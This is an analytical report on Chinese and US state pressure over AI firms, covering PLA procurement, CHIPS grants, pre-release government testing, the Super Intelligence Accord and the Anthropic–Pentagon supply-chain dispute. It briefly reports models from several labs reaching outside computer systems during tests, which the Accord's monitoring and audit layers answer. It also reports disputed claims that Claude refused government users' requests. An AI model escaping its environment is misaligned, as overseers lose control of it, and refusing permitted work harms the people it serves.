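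The leading private supplier was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and another for a decision-support system. It used to belong to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that the US government put on the Entity List in 2019. iFlytek reportedly sold its stake in 2021, but the new owners included its own executives.

American officials have made broader claims about better-known companies. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence services, and that it appeared more than 150 times in PLA procurement records. In November the *Financial Times* reported a White House memo accusing Alibaba of helping the Chinese military target the United States, which Alibaba denied. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent to its list of companies it considers linked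 to the Chinese military, but Washington later approved Tencent as a buyer of H200s. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that all four Chinese companies highlighted in a congressional committee's report are on that list.

The 150 mentions of DeepSeek in tenders are good evidence that the PLA uses its models, but they don't show that the lab itself works for the PLA. The models are open-weight, so a contractor can install them for the PLA without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. 100 Trust, a private company in Taiyuan, has won some of the PLA's largest contracts for this kind of work. A PLA contract with DeepSeek, or proof that the lab's staff had adapted a model for military use, would be evidence that the lab works for the PLA.

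The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs have been deeply involved in the military-industrial complex. It contrasts them with Anthropic, which has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency. The lack of evidence may reflect Chinese secrecy as much as what the labs actually do. Chinese law also requires companies to assist intelligence work, so DeepSeek might be unable to refuse a request.

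The public evidence supports a narrower claim than the one American officials make. The PLA buys AI from many private companies and uses models from leading labs. Those labs may also do direct, extensive military work, but this has not been proven. The PLA's use of their models still gives Washington a reason to limit chip sales, because the PLA benefits from a better DeepSeek model whether or not DeepSeek intends it to.

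### The paradox of control

Beijing can compel a lab more easily than Washington can, but the lab may then do worse work. Good labs need elite engineers, contact with researchers elsewhere, paying customers and the freedom to drop failed designs. If officials made such choices, the best staff might leave and the rest might spend their time satisfying ministries. The Cairo Review calls this a paradox of control and predicts it will deter Beijing from taking over labs except in a crisis.

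The technology crackdown of 2020 to 2022 mostly concerned competition, debt and the power of big companies at home, so rivalry with the United States was not its main cause. In November 2020, officials halted a $37 billion share sale by Ant Group, a payments company founded by Jack Ma, days after he had criticised financial regulators. The next year they fined Alibaba, which Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. The rivalry mattered more in the case of the ride-hailing company Didi, because officials feared that a New York listing could expose Chinese data. They removed Didi from app stores days after it listed there in 2021, and fined it about 8 billion yuan in 2022.

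The campaign wiped out much of the companies' market value and made investors wary. When OpenAI released ChatGPT near the end of the campaign, Chinese companies were cutting costs and avoiding attention. That may have slowed their response, though pandemic lockdowns and American chip controls were hurting them at the same time.

There is less sign of lasting damage to AI research. Alibaba, which paid the largest fine, went on to produce the Qwen models. MacroPolo found that the share of top researchers working in China rose, which gives little reason to think the crackdown drove them out. Nobody knows how many more would have stayed or returned without it.

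Beijing has tried to reassure private companies. Xi Jinping met Alibaba's Jack Ma, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and other founders in February 2025, and China passed a law promoting the private economy that spring. Alibaba announced a three-year AI investment plan a week after the meeting.

DeepSeek's rise partly supports the argument for leaving labs alone. Liang funded the company with profits from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the American controls began. DeepSeek did not need state venture capital, and it hired many recent graduates of Chinese universities. But Zhipu took money from several state funds and still built strong models, so state backing does not necessarily hold a lab back.

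Comparing DeepSeek before and after R1 is a closer test, because the lab is the same in both periods. It trained V3 and R1 on chips it had chosen, then was delayed for months after officials encouraged it to use Huawei's. But Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip during those months, so the delay cannot be attributed entirely to Beijing's guidance.

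## US mobilisation by money, contracts and voluntary agreement

The US government also influences AI companies by offering them incentives such as money, land, permits and contracts. It has become a large shareholder in one chip maker. AI companies have also signed voluntary agreements with the White House. Officials present much of this as a national effort to win the AI race. The effort resembles wartime mobilisation in some ways, but it is smaller and looser.

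### What counts as mobilisation

Mobilisation is a state's coordinated use of money, purchases, permits and orders to direct private industry towards a national goal. Governments routinely subsidise companies and buy from them, but this support counts as mobilisation only when it serves a common goal, some body coordinates it, and it comes with conditions that change what companies do.

A tax deduction for new servers does not count as mobilisation, because any company can claim it and owes nothing in return. A hospital agency's purchase of a chatbot to answer letters is ordinary procurement, because the agency is meeting its own need and the supplier carries on as before. A grant counts as mobilisation if it is part of a plan to make advanced chips in the US and the chip maker must stop expanding in China to get it.

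The War Production Board is the best American example of how a state can mobilise companies fully without owning them. President Franklin Roosevelt set it up in January 1942, and the next month it stopped the production of civilian cars. American factories built more than 3 million cars in 1941 but only 139 in 1943, because they were making tanks, lorries and aircraft engines instead. The board also rationed steel, copper and aluminium. It supervised production of about $183 billion of weapons and supplies, and the government paid for roughly two-thirds of the new factories. At the peak, defence took about 37 per cent of national output. The manufacturers stayed private and made profits, and many of the board's officials were executives on loan from industry.

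### What Washington offers and what it asks

| Inducement | What companies can get | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grants (2022) | $39 billion for chip factories and suppliers | Ten-year limits on expansion in China |
| Federal land (2025) | Sites for data centres and faster permits | Developers pay for construction and arrange their own power |
| AI export programme (2025) | Government loans, guarantees and diplomatic help | A complete American package that complies with export controls |
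| Genesis Mission (2025) | Joint work with the national laboratories | Work on scientific problems the government chooses |
| Pentagon contracts (2025) | Up to $200 million for each of four labs | Prototypes for military and office use |

The CHIPS Act has the strictest conditions. For ten years, a company that takes a grant may not expand its advanced chip production in China by more than 5 per cent. Companies with large grants also had to agree to share unexpectedly high profits with the government. TSMC won $6.6 billion for its factories in Arizona, payable as it reached agreed milestones. A separate tax credit, originally 25 per cent, would be worth about $16 billion if all of the $65 billion that TSMC then planned to invest qualified.

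TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, two years before Congress passed the CHIPS Act, so the grants probably did more to enlarge and secure the project than to create it. Europe and Japan also subsidise chip factories, and the United States might have done so even without the rivalry, if only because of the chip shortage during the pandemic. But the limits on China would not exist without the rivalry.

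The federal government offers land for data centres but little money. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. President Trump dropped the Biden administration's condition that developers on federal land bring clean power. In March 2026 seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge", which the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) describes as a promise that new data centres would not raise household electricity prices. The companies promised to secure their own power and pay for grid upgrades, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge*. The pledge dealt with a domestic political problem and had little to do with China.

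The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was meant to tie such measures together. It recommends more than 90 actions to federal agencies but provides no funding. Although the plan opens by declaring a race, some of its conditions are unrelated to China. It recommends that agencies buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias", and that they consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funds.

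The export programme is more directly tied to the rivalry. Trump created it through a White House order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), to get American technology, standards and governance models "adopted worldwide". Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models and applications, and the government can help foreign buyers pay for the ones it selects. The programme rewards companies for selling abroad, but the chip rule of November 2026 makes many of those sales harder.

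Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. It directs the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI research. Officials met 24 technology companies in December, including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Long, 2025, *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*). The mission has a common goal and a coordinator, but the department announced only about $320 million for it that month. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or well over $30 billion in today's money.

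The Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in June and July 2025. It committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at the start. These sums were too small to have decided what the labs built. The contracts mattered more because they gave the Pentagon a reason to care about the labs' terms of use, which led to its dispute with Anthropic in 2026.

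### The state as shareholder

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 each, about 17 per cent below the market price. This gave it 9.9 per cent of the company, which designs processors and is also the main American hope for manufacturing advanced chips. Almost none of the money was new, so the government in effect turned a grant into a purchase. Of the total, $5.7 billion came from CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the military.

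The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received a five-year warrant to buy another 5 per cent of the shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent. Selling that business would therefore let the government dilute the other shareholders, which gives Intel a reason to keep it.

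In other respects the deal reduced the government's control over Intel. The company received its money sooner and no longer had to reach the construction milestones in its grant, and the government gave up its right to a share of high profits. Judged by its conditions, the original grant was the stronger tool for mobilisation, because the milestones required Intel to build something and a passive shareholding requires very little.

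In June 2026 Trump said the government might also take stakes in AI labs, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI would donate shares to a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*). The administration was reportedly discussing a stake with OpenAI but had settled no terms (Chen, 2026, *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*). In July the *Financial Times* reported that Sam Altman was suggesting that the leading AI companies each give the government a 5 per cent stake (recounted in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Days later, PYMNTS reported that Anthropic was not part of any such talks (2026, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*).

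No deal appears to have followed by early December. In September, OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A 5 per cent stake at that valuation would be worth $70 billion, nearly eight times what the government paid for its Intel shares. A share of profits would bring in nothing while OpenAI runs at a loss. The closest Washington has come to profit-sharing is the cut it took from Nvidia's chip sales to China.

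A government stake in an AI lab would give the public part of the gains from AI. The lab might also expect friendlier treatment, which is the main objection to such stakes. An administration that owned shares in OpenAI but not in Anthropic would profit from delaying an Anthropic release. Altman's idea that every leading lab should contribute would remove this bias between the labs that took part, but the government would still have a reason to protect them all from newcomers. Government stakes would also do little to keep American technology from China.

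### Thirty days' early access

Some labs already let the government test their models before release. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced voluntary agreements for this with several developers, as the accounting firm EY noted. Trump extended the practice on 2 June with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in three steps:

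1. A developer asks whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of how well the model can attack computer systems.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

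An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones, a 90-day delay would cut that lead in released models by half, and a 30-day delay would cut it by a sixth. The actual loss could be smaller, because a lab can finish its own tests during the delay and keep using the model internally.

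The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no deadline for releasing it to the public. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) warns that a lab and the government could keep a model within a small circle indefinitely. It adds that a lab might want to join because the leading companies help write the rules and gain official approval as responsible developers, while smaller competitors have to catch up from outside.

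The order states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing. Just Security considers this a small concession, because the president could not have imposed such licensing without a statute. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* adds that the order creates an official test of when a model has become dangerous, which a compulsory system would need.

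The administration completed the detailed framework in August and kept it private. On 4 August, the administration showed a draft to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies (Fortune, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Smaller labs complained about the secrecy (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Later that month, an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). In mid-October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covers and whether it stops labs from sharing models with allied governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

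China is at most a background reason for the order. The order mentions adversaries and American dominance but doesn't name a country. Its immediate cause was the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, which would have worried Washington regardless of who else was building AI. The rivalry probably did more to weaken the order than to bring it about, since a main argument against a longer review was that it might slow American labs.

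### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use;
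- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor;
- a committee of independent board members that receives reports from all of them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duty, although it mentions that laws might follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The same day, Trump repeated his support for building data centres rapidly, which many communities oppose. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also reports that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

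The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is one of its vice chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company promised:

| Promise | Due by the end of |
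|---|---|
| Staff of its own who watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| A published plan, with dates, for technical safeguards | December 2026 |
| Basic in-house standards for those safeguards | January 2027 |
| A meeting of independent directors to review compliance (an aim only) | January 2027 |

A company could meet all five deadlines without changing a model. It has to hire an auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. The standards are internal. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure that models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways". That problem led to the Accord, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached outside systems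 during tests. Because the Accord was a response to accidents at American labs, something like it would probably have appeared without the rivalry.

### When an agreement stops being voluntary

A company can have little choice about signing an agreement even when no law requires it to sign. A lab weighs the benefit of signing (*b*) against the cost (*c*), and also considers the harm it expects if it refuses, which is the probability of retaliation (*p*) times the resulting loss (*L*). It signs when *b* + *pL* is greater than *c*. The agreement is voluntary if *b* alone exceeds *c*, and coerced if the lab signs only because of the threat.

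Suppose giving the government early access costs a lab $100 million in delayed sales and brings it $40 million in contracts and goodwill. The lab would refuse, because it would lose $60 million. But if it also sees a one-in-ten chance that refusing will lead to a shutdown costing $1 billion, refusing has an expected cost of $100 million. The lab would then agree, even if nobody had explicitly threatened a shutdown.

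The companies have a lot to lose. Nvidia needs export licences. OpenAI, Google and xAI have defence work, and every lab depends on new data centres that need permits and power. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order on early access, the Commerce Department issued an order to Anthropic that showed all of them the government could take a model off the market within hours. The head of BIS later explicitly linked the Commerce order to the voluntary process in testimony to Congress.

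The limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best evidence of coercion. Altman called it "bad news" that the government had asked for a limited preview instead of the open launch planned for 26 June. The administration approved a broad launch about 12 days later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI evidently thought complying would do it more harm than good, but complied anyway. It may have shared some of the government's worries about hacking, so government pressure may not have been its only reason.

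The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, concludes that the system is voluntary "in name only". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a lab had to do to win approval. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in one company after another. Secrecy increases the pressure on labs, because a lab that cannot read the rules can protect itself only by keeping officials happy.

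The Accord looks much more voluntary. Its demands are light, most of the signatories already tested their models and had safety staff, and each gained good publicity at a time of public alarm. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither appears to have suffered for it.

Companies can also put pressure on the government. Greg Brockman, who signed the Accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a pro-Trump political committee. The NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos, and officials depend on labs to explain what new models can do. The largest companies may therefore be able to negotiate terms that a smaller lab could not.

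### How much the state has redirected

Public funding is small compared with the companies' own spending. The CHIPS Act grants, the four Pentagon contracts at their maximum value and the Genesis Mission's first funding add up to about $40 billion, or $8 billion a year if spread over five years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, about 80 times that annual amount. The $40 billion excludes tax credits, which may be larger than the grants, but even if the public total were several times higher, the companies would still be paying for nearly everything. By contrast, the government paid for most of the new factories in the Second World War.

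Washington has brought more chip manufacturing to the United States, limited grant recipients' expansion in China, delayed the public launch of at least one OpenAI model, and gained a say in which organisations see some models first. But no official has told Google to stop building one kind of model and start on another, or divided the supply of Nvidia chips among the labs as the War Production Board divided steel. The half-share limit on H200 exports reserves chips for American buyers, but the market determines which buyers get them.

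Chip manufacturing comes closest to passing the test for mobilisation, since the CHIPS Act had a clear goal, one department in charge and conditions attached to its funding. The Intel deal then weakened some of those conditions. Among the labs, the shared goal is mostly a slogan, and coordination is poor. The Super Intelligence Force is too new to have settled disputes such as the one over selling chips abroad. The government has gained influence over when the labs release models and to whom, which limits their freedom but does not direct their work towards a national purpose.

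A defender of the mobilisation view could reply that Washington spends little because it does not need to spend more. Car makers would not have built tanks in 1942 without orders and public money, whereas the labs are already building what the government wants as fast as they can. This fairly explains the low spending, but it also means the state has redirected very little.

The balance could change if private money ran short. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee loans for data centres. Altman quickly said OpenAI did not want guarantees, and Sacks ruled out a federal bailout. A lab that needed public money to finish its data centres would, like a chip maker applying for a CHIPS Act grant, have to accept much stricter conditions than those in the Accord.

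## Compulsion when a company refuses

An American company can normally turn down a government contract. The main exception is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to fill government orders first and direct industrial output for national defence. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which refused to allow two military uses of its Claude models. The Pentagon instead barred Anthropic from its supply chain, and judges have disagreed over whether it could legally do so.

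### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Act early in the Korean War. Four of its seven parts, including those on wage and price controls, lapsed in the 1950s, and Congress has renewed the rest for a few years at a time. Three of the surviving powers could apply to AI companies.

*Priority orders.* The government can rate an order, and the company must then fill it before ordinary orders. The Pentagon rates about 300,000 orders a year, mostly for routine supplies. The company still gets paid, and the Act protects it against claims from customers whose orders it delays. Under Commerce Department regulations, a company may reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Otherwise, wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, and a court can order the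 company to comply.

The president can allocate materials, services and facilities among users. To control a material's distribution in the general market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that meeting defence needs would otherwise seriously disrupt that market. The government used this power in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves in the country. In principle, it could also use the power to reserve part of Nvidia's output for defence work.

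*Information.* The Defense Production Act lets the government demand records and reports, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Biden administration's 2023 AI order used the Act to impose reporting requirements, according to The Cairo Review. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and owners had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS proposed making the reports quarterly, but Trump revoked the order before BIS had adopted a rule. Critics said a law about military supplies was a poor basis for regulating commercial software, and no court settled the question.

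### Three hypothetical orders

Suppose the Pentagon places a rated order for three months' use of 20,000 AI chips with a cloud company that owns 100,000 and has rented out 95,000. The company provides 5,000 chips from its spare capacity and takes the other 15,000 from existing customers. Such an order is close to what Congress had in mind in 1950. The company already rents out chips, so it cannot claim that it does not supply them. An AI lab that lost its chips during a training run would probably have no claim for damages.

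The outcome is less certain if the government orders a lab to hand over an existing model. If the Pentagon orders access on the lab's usual terms, the lab would probably have to comply. If the Pentagon wants the model without the lab's usage policy, a court would have to decide whether that policy is one of the lab's regular terms of sale. The lab would argue that it is, because every customer accepts one. The government would argue that the exception for regular terms covers matters such as price and payment, and that a lab cannot decide how the military uses its model, just as a maker of artillery shells cannot choose the targets.

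An order for the model's weights would be harder to defend if the lab sells only access, because the Commerce Department's rules make an exception for items a company does not supply. But the department could change that exception, and the Act itself requires only that the company be capable of filling the order. The government would also have to pay for the weights, and nobody knows the fair price of a frontier model's weights.

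The government would have the weakest case for ordering a lab to retrain a model without its limits, because that would be an order for a new product. The best precedent is from March 2020, when Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors was already working with a ventilator maker and did not fight the order. The Act also excludes contracts of employment, so the government could not stop the lab's engineers from resigning.

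A lab could also object to retraining on free-speech grounds. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression. A lab that trains a model to follow written principles could argue that it makes similar choices. The government would answer that it was buying a tool, and no court has decided the question.

### The steel seizure case

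A president who found the Act too narrow might claim that national security alone was sufficient authority. President Harry Truman tried this in April 1952, when a strike threatened steel production during the Korean War. He ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman lacked the power to seize them. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories in labour disputes but rejected the idea.

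Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. A rated order for cloud computing has Congress's authority behind it, but seizing a lab's weights probably would not. The Defense Production Act originally let presidents requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953, and a court could take the lapse as a sign that Congress did not want presidents to have that power. Rivalry with China would be unlikely to change the result, since Truman's order was struck down even during the Korean War.

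### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Its Pentagon contract of July 2025 was to run for two years. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could select a target and launch a strike by itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these facts as undisputed.

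In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to be able to veto lawful operations. In January 2026 its head, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

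The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the contractor as the data company Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

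On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

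The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments that depended on it six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon, which provides cloud services to both the military and Anthropic, to choose between them. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

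The formal designations followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said "we are very close here", but no contract resulted. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the ban, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if it remained in place.

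### Two designations and two rulings

A supply-chain risk designation is a government finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier's products from certain government work. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
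| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious additions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious additions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin had already suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the § 3252 designation in March, and in August she ruled against all three. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Nobody at the Pentagon had called the limits on Claude a security risk in the two years they had been in place.

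Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first, because it could have corrected Michael's basic mistake in warning that the company might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government then argued that AI models are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that it cannot inspect them like hardware, as NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported. The same is true of models from OpenAI or Google, and Lin concluded that only the Pentagon's lack of trust set Anthropic apart. She left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another company.

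Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, backed the Pentagon in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it does not explain why a company that sells boots to the Pentagon should have to stop using Claude for its payroll.

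The appeals court in Washington considered only the § 4713 designation, and reached the opposite result. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave these reasons in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026):

- *The statute.* The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its use. The law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so good intentions are no defence.
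- *The evidence.* Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The quarrel over the operation abroad left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.
- *Future versions.* Anthropic may be unable to reach an installed model, but it shapes each new one, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions for ever.
- *Fair process.* The Pentagon sent its reasons on 19 March, considered Anthropic's reply and confirmed its decision on 3 June, so the lack of earlier notice did no harm.
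- *Free speech.* The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it supports regulation of AI.

The evidence of refusals is weaker than it first appears. In one case from 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude, which has more restrictions than the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The two disputed limits on the Pentagon's use existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Michael's fear that a future version might refuse orders is more reasonable, but testing before use should reveal most refusals.

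Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent she read "manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". On that reading, the law covers deliberate subversion by deceptive means and doesn't apply to a company that openly states and enforces its contract terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

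CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar point about other contractors. Many software companies sell under licences that limit use, and under the majority's reading any of them might be treated as a security risk for enforcing one. The majority is probably right that the law can apply to an American company with no foreign ties, since it covers "any person". But Henderson has the better reading of "manipulate", because the law's list starts with sabotage, which suggests that Congress did not mean to punish suppliers for openly refusing a term.

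The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about § 3252, whose definition is narrower. The courts do differ on free speech, partly because they judged different acts. Katsas reviewed an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, while Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from private companies.

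On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own wording indicates different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

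The Pentagon and its contractors cannot use Claude in Pentagon systems unless the full court intervenes. Other agencies can use it, and defence contractors can do unrelated business with Anthropic. Anthropic kept its two limits but lost a large customer. The government never forced it to supply anything, so the dispute did not test the Defense Production Act.

### How far China was part of the dispute

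China played little part in the government's case. Neither Trump's post nor Hegseth's mentions China. The reasons Lin quotes from Michael's memo are Anthropic's contract terms, its supposed wish to approve operations, its statements to the press and its questions about the operation in Venezuela. The Pentagon would probably have wanted the same freedom to use Claude whichever country it saw as its main rival.

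Anthropic's side used the rivalry slightly more in its arguments. The company stressed that it had no ties to foreign adversaries. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta and other supporters told the appeals court that Anthropic's position strengthens the American edge in AI, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. This argument concerned the designation's consequences, and the legal questions did not depend on it.

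The statutes have a closer connection to foreign rivals. Congress passed the earlier one because it feared attacks through a global electronics industry, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services and terrorists. Congress passed the later one in 2018, the same year it restricted federal purchases from Huawei. Hegseth thus used laws written largely with foreign threats in mind against an American company in a domestic dispute.

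The Cairo Review argues more broadly that competition with China makes every advance in AI a security matter, and so draws the state towards the labs. That may help explain why the Pentagon valued Claude so highly, but it does not explain why the Pentagon objected to these two limits.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), any further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency. The labs had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

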